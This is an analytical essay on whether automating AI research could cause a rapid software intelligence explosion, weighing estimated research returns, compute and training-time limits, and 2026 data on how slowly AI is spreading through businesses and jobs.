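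Suppose the available chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and progress is speeding up. New ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the work needed for each doubling.

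By the definition of *r*, efficiency is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power *r*. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Meanwhile, the number of automated researchers has doubled, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

If *r* is 1, the work and the workforce both double each time software efficiency doubles, so every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 2, the work grows by only 41%, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If *r* is 0.7, the work grows 2.7-fold, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The table shows the results when the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

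| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 87 months | 321 months |

Change could be rapid at first even if *r* is low. Companies could run far more automated researchers than the number of people they now employ, so Forethought thinks the first doubling might take only a month or two. If it takes one month and *r* is 0.7, software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year, before progress becomes slow.

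### How large is r?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled four times while cumulative effort doubled twice, *r* was 2. Most of the available estimates come from Epoch AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares two of these, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with other estimates.

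| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Forethought |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 1.6 | not given | Forethought |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Tadepalli |
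| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | not given | Forethought |

Most of these estimates are above 1, though several of the ranges extend below it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate the implications of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

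Forethought's own range for *r* is wider. Forethought raises the historical estimates because they leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and because new abilities matter more than cheaper versions of old ones. Each correction could double *r*, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers got more chips every year and automated researchers would not. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 20 months at the top of that range and more than 500 years at the bottom, so the range is too wide to show whether to expect an explosion.

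The correction for chips may also be too small. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains in language models came from changes whose benefits grew as developers used more computing power. According to Tadepalli, the gains that did not depend on scale totaled only 2.6-fold over eleven years, or about 9% a year. Research staff at the labs have recently grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of 1.09 (yearly efficiency growth) by the logarithm of 2.4 (yearly staff growth) gives an *r* of about 0.1. Staff probably grew more slowly in the earlier years, which would raise *r* but leave it well below 1.

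However, that figure is too pessimistic. If automated researchers discovered something as good as the Transformer tomorrow, they could use it immediately on today's enormous stock of chips. They would miss only the extra gains that the Transformer kept bringing as its users bought more chips. How much of past progress depended on that growth in chips is still unclear, and it affects the value of *r* more than the differences between the estimates in the table do.

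### Experiments and training runs

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If every useful experiment required a tenth of the computing power of a full training run, a million automated researchers could run no more experiments at once than ten people could. They could choose better experiments, catch mistakes before starting and stop failing experiments early, but the chips would still limit them.

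Forethought gives two reasons why limited computing power might not stop an explosion. As software becomes more efficient, an experiment of a given size needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than discovering which new method will work best there, and many ideas that help small models don't help large ones.

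Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments must grow that way. If they must, a developer's progress will still depend mostly on how many chips it can buy, even after AI has replaced its researchers.

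Training also takes time, and the longest runs now last three months or more. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten these runs. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain lets a company train a new model in a third of the time and still make it effectively ten times larger. The company could also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. If successive runs kept getting shorter, training time would delay the explosion but not prevent it.

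Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that most mathematical models of the subject miss the importance of this delay. The formula above allows infinitely many doublings in a finite time. At *r* = 2, if the first doubling takes six months, efficiency would become infinite after about 20.5 months. Ord points out that real progress comes in rounds, since someone has to finish a better AI before it can help build the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

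Suppose each generation of AI tools squares the capability of the last, so that capability goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. If every generation takes three months, growth is much faster than exponential, but capability is still finite on any given date. It can become infinite by some date only if the generations get shorter so quickly that their total length is finite. Generations of 1 month, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to two months, but with generations of 1 month, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit.

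Ord expects progress to accelerate while AI takes over the research and the rounds shrink, then to continue at a steady and much higher rate of growth once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally to level off as the possible improvements run out. In the *r* = 2 example, if no doubling could take less than three months, ten doublings would take about 34 months instead of 20. At *r* = 1.2, the same minimum would add less than two months. Training time therefore mainly limits the most extreme predictions, and software could still become a thousand times as efficient in about three years.

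Ord also warns that past progress cannot show whether growth will eventually explode, because that depends on how the process behaves at levels it has not yet reached. This problem affects both estimates of *r* and Hanson's argument from past software.

### Tasks that only people can do

All these calculations assume that AI can do every research task. Tadepalli models the earlier period, when some tasks still need people. He separates AI's capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all) from its efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power).

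If only efficiency improves, companies can run more and more AI researchers, but people hold them up. As with Jones and Tonetti's weak links, unlimited work on some tasks cannot replace the rest. With Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can make up for another, the limit is

maximum research output = output of people alone ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^2.56

Unlimited AI raises research output at most about sixfold if half of the tasks require people, and at most about 370-fold if a tenth of them do.

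If only capability improves, AI can help with more tasks, but the same chips have to do all of them. The total amount of AI work does not grow, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find. An explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve, and each has its own version of *r*. Doubling cumulative research must more than double both efficiency and the maximum output in the formula.

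Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns for efficiency is 1.07, barely enough. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of this progress to software and the rest to more chips, and estimates returns of 3.45 for capability.

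Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the ranges the evidence allows. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, and his model leaves out the chips that experiments need. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than better data on all his other inputs combined.

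The estimate for capability is probably less secure than it looks. It is based on 96 tasks, and METR's longest tasks take a person about 16 hours. Tadepalli extrapolates from the pattern in task lengths to research projects that last months, and assumes that an AI able to do tasks of one length can do every shorter task. But long projects may require abilities that short tasks hardly test, such as recognising after six weeks that the original question was bad. If a few of these abilities turn out to be hard to automate, the share of work that needs people could stop shrinking long before it reaches zero. Hanson's description of progress as thousands of small insights from many people would then hold for longer than one would expect from the trend.

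### Small steps and rapid change

None of these models requires a big invention, because small improvements can add up to fast progress if they come often enough. Forethought says its analysis does not depend on sudden jumps in ability. If every innovation improved efficiency by 1%, ten doublings would take about 700 innovations. At *r* = 2, automated researchers would produce all of them in 20 months.

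Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued similarly in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at something, somebody will usually have built a slightly worse one that people are already using. He expected the world economy to double within four years before it first doubled within one year. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but a four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, which no large country has sustained.

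Christiano also answered the argument that humans became dominant suddenly, after a fairly small change from other apes. Evolution did not select apes for skill at science or technology, he wrote, so an easy improvement in those skills could go unmade for a long time. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they are more likely to find such improvements early. This answer is only partly convincing, because developers can also work towards the wrong goal for years, as they did when they trained language models that were too large for the amount of text they used.

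Tom Davidson's 2023 study for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, describes progress that is gradual but fast. In his model, AI gradually takes over more of the economy's work, including research on software and chips, while companies also spend more on training. His central estimate was that about three years would pass between AI that could do 20% of jobs and AI that could do all of them.

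Suppose, in round numbers, that going from 20% to 100% takes a 10,000-fold increase in effective computing power (more chips combined with better software). If computing power grows 25-fold a year, the change takes just under three years, but the increase in any single month is only 31%. Someone who looked only for sudden breakthroughs might not notice anything unusual until the process was well advanced. Davidson's estimate is about what AI could do, but firms may take much longer to use it.

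Under the formula for *r*, a short lead could also grow into a large advantage. If two developers have the same number of chips and automate their research three months apart, with *r* = 2, a first doubling of six months and no copying, the leader's software is 37% more efficient when the rival starts. Sixteen months later it is nine times as efficient as the rival's, although the lead is still three months. The feedback is also stronger inside a leading AI company than it was in Engelbart's team, because the company produces more of the progress it uses. A company that produces a fifth of that progress gets a 10% speed-up from making its researchers 50% more productive, compared with 0.5% in Yudkowsky's example. A 10% speed-up is still too small to leave behind rivals that keep copying the company.

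### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI now does a large and growing share of the work at leading developers. According to company figures collected by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In August 2026, it completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March.

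These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. If programming takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researchers can work at most 1.67 times as fast. The gain is smaller if they spend the saved time checking the AI's code or waiting for chips to run their experiments.

Programmers' impressions are also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. Several AI researchers told Forethought that GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant, had roughly doubled their productivity at writing code. But in a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's agents are far more capable than the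 tools in that trial, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to want more trials.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, which is the most direct evidence on the pace of research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

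The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to say the opposite. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. He may have had newer results in mind, and he also has commercial reasons to make the company's progress sound impressive. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster improvement.

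Both statements could still be true. Because ideas get harder to find, even a constant rate of progress requires more and more research effort. If software efficiency doubles every six months and *r* is 1.2, cumulative effort has to double about every seven months to maintain that pace. AI could supply much of the extra effort and be a major factor in the gains while the capability index kept rising at its old rate. The steady index shows that, up to October 2026, the loop at one of the leading companies was too weak to produce a clear acceleration.

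AI also still fails at some of the work that full automation would require. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 could not solve some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) answer "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate the organisation.

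Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains from newer systems are probably approaching the level needed for an explosion, and extrapolate that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. Their group includes people from OpenAI and Anthropic, who can see evidence that outsiders can't, but it also includes both people who wrote the Forethought report, so its agreement with that report is not independent support. So far, AI has behaved as Hanson would expect of a powerful new set of programming tools. But it has been widely used for research only for a short time, so this record is weak evidence about what would happen if people were no longer necessary.

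### Cheaper software

The effect on the cost of ordinary software is easier to see. Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, had about 535,000 lines when Jarred Sumner moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner says the job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer did most of this work with support from a team, and the AI bill was about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer thought the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

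GitHub's own estimate is a better guide than COCOMO's formula for new software, which, with average ratings, gives about 2,900 person-months for a program the size of Bun. The formula doesn't suit a rewrite, which starts with a finished program that shows exactly what the new one should do. If GitHub's team had ten people and took 18 months, the old method would have needed 180 person-months, about fifty times what one engineer can work in three and a half months. The true saving was smaller because other people helped. Both examples are also success stories told by people involved in them or close to them, and companies rarely publicise a rewrite that they had to abandon.

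Even so, savings anywhere near this size are a problem for the AI-as-software assumption, which estimates the costs of future tools from those of past ones. AI seems to reduce costs most where a program can check the result automatically, and much less where people have to decide what to build or wait for an experiment. If AI made all software fifty times cheaper, the same projects would still be the best value for money, and cost and value would be as closely correlated as before, but uneven savings can change both. For example, a software rewrite and an open-ended research project might be equally valuable and each cost $10 million without AI. If AI cut the cost of the rewrite to $200,000 and that of the research to $8 million, the rewrite would be forty times better value for money.

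In the earlier model, where tools differ in value and in the effort needed to build them, builders would start with the valuable tools that AI had made easy to build. Progress would speed up, then slow down again once they had finished the work AI can do with little effort, unless AI had by then become good at the rest. Observers could easily mistake the initial speedup for the start of an intelligence explosion.

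Large programs become harder to change as they age, which Hanson has long regarded as an important limit on them. Cheap rewriting also weakens this limit. Companies used to keep old code because replacing it cost too much, and now they can replace it more often. Rivals could use the same method to imitate a program that took decades to build, such as SAP's business systems, and catch up sooner. But Sumner and GitHub both had the original code to work from, while a rival would usually have to work out what the program does without seeing its code.

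## How gradually has automation spread through the economy?

AI's capabilities have grown much faster than its diffusion, meaning how widely people use it and how much it changes their work. By late 2026 AI models could prove new theorems and rewrite half a million lines of code, but only about a quarter of American businesses used AI, and very few had changed their staffing because of it.

Part of the gap comes from the cost of adapting software to new settings, which Hanson planned to model in 2015. A company that buys access to an AI model still has to connect the model to its records and decide who checks the output and what happens when it is wrong. Suppose a program costs $1 million to write and $50,000 to adapt to each of 10,000 workplaces. Adapting it everywhere costs $500 million, so even if AI wrote the program for free, the total cost would fall by only 0.2%.

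### Software and brain emulations

In the George Mason University proposal, Hanson expected the change to an economy of emulations (software copies of human brains) to be "especially jerky and disruptive", because an almost complete emulation is worth very little. If developers took twenty years over either project, ordinary software would earn money and change people's jobs for most of that time, while emulations would do almost nothing until the end.

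Emulations would also need much less adapting than ordinary software, which usually enters a workplace one task at a time, with people rearranging the remaining work around it. A copy of an experienced accountant would already know the job and could use the same forms, programs and office procedures as the original. Once one copy worked, a company could put thousands to work as fast as it could buy computers to run them.

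### Twenty years of job ratings

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) later tested whether a revolution in automation had already begun. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes jobs through surveys. One survey question is "How automated is your current job?", with five possible answers from "not at all automated" to "completely automated" (SHRM, *Jobs at Risk Appendix*). Scholl and Hanson collected 1,505 expert reports on the automation of 832 types of American job between 1999 and 2019.

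A job's pay, the number of people employed in it and two existing scores of its vulnerability to future automation together accounted for about 15% of the variation in how automated jobs were. The best 25 of 251 O*NET job features accounted for about 55%, and adding pay, employment and the vulnerability scores improved that little. The strongest predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, and another was the importance of repeating the same tasks. Both suggest ordinary mechanical automation more than machine learning.

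If a new technology had been automating new kinds of work, the best predictors of automation should have changed over the twenty years. In his blog post *Automation*, Hanson reported no significant change in the predictors or in the average level of automation. On average, jobs that became more automated didn't gain or lose pay or workers. Only one of six statistical terms was significant, and it linked more automation with more employment. At the usual 5% threshold, six independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about a quarter of the time.

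The ratings have a serious weakness, which Scholl and Hanson acknowledged. If people's idea of what counts as "automated" drifted over time, automation could have increased greatly without changing the average rating. Their results give some reason to suspect this. The features of jobs had become more suitable for automation, perhaps because companies had automated neighbouring tasks, and these features predicted automation as well as before. The average rating should therefore have risen by about a third of a standard deviation, but it did not rise. Either people's standards for "automated" rose or employers were slow to automate the newly suitable work.

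The study appeared in the journal *Economics Letters* in 2020. In a May 2025 note added to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson reported Scholl's finding that five more years of data hardly changed the results. But O*NET updates only about 100 jobs a year, so its ratings would be slow to reflect a change that began with ChatGPT.

Later work makes the problem of drifting standards look worse. Sampson (2024), in *Predicting Job Automation*, compared O*NET's 2011 and 2023 automation ratings for 397 recently surveyed jobs. The rating fell for 61% of them and rose for 38%, and the average fell by 0.12 points on the five-point scale. American work is very unlikely to have become less automated in those years. Sampson suggests that people who once counted a word processor as automation now take it for granted. He also points out that the most automated work drops out of the data, because the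 surveys cover workers such as travel agents but not the booking websites that replace them. Both problems undermine the finding that average automation stayed flat. They affect the finding about predictors less, because it depends on how jobs compare with one another.

Sampson also found that the jobs that were least automated in 2011 tended to have the largest increases in automation, and wonders whether AI is reaching professional work. That may be true, but each rating comes from only about 30 people. A job with an unusually low rating in one survey will tend to get a higher one in the next, even if nothing about the job has changed.

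*A Data-Driven Exploration of the Race between Human Labor and Machines* used the same ratings and did find a changing pattern. It grouped 182 skills into 15 types of task and measured how closely each type was associated with automated jobs in 2008 and 2020. The association grew stronger for physical tasks, whose share of employment fell, but also for management and work with other people, where employment rose. These measures are relative, so they can't show whether work as a whole became more automated.

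An average effect near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. MIT economist David Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that pay falls but more people can do a job when automation reduces the expertise it requires, whereas pay rises and fewer people qualify when automation removes the easy tasks and leaves the expert ones. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, Autor gives the examples of taxi drivers, whose numbers rose 249% between 2000 and 2020 while their pay stagnated, and proofreaders, whose pay rose while their numbers fell.

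Scholl and Hanson concluded that workers have little to fear even if an automation revolution does come. That conclusion goes beyond their data, because they studied jobs that people still held and machines had only partly automated.

### Who uses AI in 2026

According to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 25.0% of US business establishments now use AI, and another 28.2% expect to within six months. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it. When the Census Bureau first asked in September 2023, only 3.7% of businesses said they used AI (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

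Some of that increase comes from a change in the question. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the measured share rose from about 10% to about 18%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that the wording changed again in October 2026. Because of an executive order, the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Nobody knows yet whether the new name affects the answers.

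The share also depends on whether one counts firms or people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. These figures are compatible because most American firms are tiny. About 57% have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 provide 56% of jobs.

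Gallup surveys employees about how often they use AI at work. The table combines Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with two earlier Gallup reports by Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026).

| Survey | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
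| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Daily use doubled in just over a year, while the share of employees who use AI at all grew by about a third. So people who already use AI are relying on it more, but mostly within their existing jobs. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations with AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

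Most firms that use AI have not adapted it to their business. In the Census Bureau's survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 64% of adopters had changed nothing in order to use AI, and 15% had built new workflows. A Census working paper on the same survey, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT, and that 66% used it only to help with tasks that people still did.

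### Busy workers, flat profits

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at organisations around the world in May and June 2026. Among those who used AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). But only 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier.

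One reason may be that people use AI for only a small part of the week. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled their speed during that time, it would save them less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

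Profit is also a poor guide to how far a technology has spread. If every accounting firm gets the same AI model and competition forces them all to lower their fees, their clients gain and the firms' profits stay flat. One sign of a larger change is that 32% of respondents to the McKinsey survey said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Cheaper programming may therefore reduce the cost of adapting AI as well as of writing new products.

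The effect on jobs is still small. In the Census survey, 2.0% of businesses said AI had reduced their total employment over the previous six months, and 2.3% said it had increased it. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies leave empty when someone quits. In June, the bank more broadly estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, or less than 0.1% of all American jobs over a year.

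Managers seem to have underestimated how quickly businesses would start using AI and overestimated how quickly it would replace people. Business use is now 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. Now 39% expect a reduction in the coming year.

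These averages come mostly from firms that use AI lightly. The Census working paper finds that firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in adapting their operations to it were more likely to have cut jobs. This correlation doesn't prove that AI caused the cuts, but it is a reason not to assume that heavier use will have equally small effects.

### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first workplaces where AI replaces people, because companies can easily divide the calls between AI and staff. If AI answers 30% of calls and the average length of the rest doesn't increase, a company needs 30% fewer staff, even though AI can't do the whole job. The blog post *Where will call center workers go* estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 when a person answers it and will cost pennies when AI does.

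Global call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters. Before that, it had not fallen year on year since 2009. But the decline is only about 2% a year, and at that rate employment would take more than thirty years to halve.

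Some earlier technologies removed jobs faster. In the US figures Sampson cites, the number of travel agents fell 45% between 2001 and 2017, or 3.7% a year, and that of telephone operators fell 90%, or about 13% a year. Those averages cover sixteen years, though, and the decline in call centres has only just begun.

The Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes many call centres, is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This growth is compatible with a worldwide decline if AI also helps companies move work to cheaper countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. An early AI translation feature on eBay had a similar effect on trade in goods, raising exports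 by 17.5%.

According to the blog post, change has been slow because "the tech isn't there yet". Some companies dismissed their call-centre staff and soon had to rehire them. The post also mentions that customers strongly prefer to talk to a person, an obstacle that better AI would not necessarily remove.

### A gradual transition or a late one?

Hanson could fairly cite these figures as support for his view. AI already earns money in many small uses, and thousands of businesses are finding those uses at their own pace. Much better models came out in 2026, but adoption rose by only several percentage points. If the main obstacle is that every workplace has its own records, rules and customers, a better model removes only part of it, and the transition will stay gradual even if AI capability jumps.

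But adoption may be slow because AI can't yet do whole jobs. An employee whose AI does 19 of 20 closely connected tasks still has to come to work for the last one. Suppose an AI could do all 20 and learn a company's procedures from its manuals and staff, as a new employee does. Like an emulation, it could take over a job without anyone redesigning the work, and its owner could copy it into thousands of similar jobs. It could also do much of the adapting itself. Davidson estimates that it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them. An AI at the start of that period might not be able to do any whole job, so today's adoption figures provide little evidence of what employers would do at the end of it.

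This second argument is the stronger of the two for full automation, because most adopters so far use AI only to help people with their tasks. But different jobs would cross the threshold at different times, and laws, customers' preferences and a shortage of chips could delay some of them for years. The argument also shouldn't be used to excuse every failed forecast of job losses.

One way to separate the two explanations is to measure how long each job takes to be automated once AI can do all of it reliably and more cheaply than a person. For example, AI might become able to resolve nearly all of a company's calls as well as its staff do. If the company still employed most of those staff three years later, adaptation and custom would be the main obstacles. If it let half of them go within a year, the earlier slowness would have been due to what AI could not yet do.

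It would also help to know how many months and engineers businesses need to put each new model to work. If a much better model takes as much work to install as the last one did, diffusion will probably remain gradual. But if each generation takes less work, AI is removing the obstacle that was expected to slow its spread.

New companies may give the earliest evidence, since they have no old procedures to change. Allen cites research that found a jump in the number of new AI-related businesses in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. If such companies could match established rivals with a tenth of the staff, customers could switch to them long before the older firms finished adapting.
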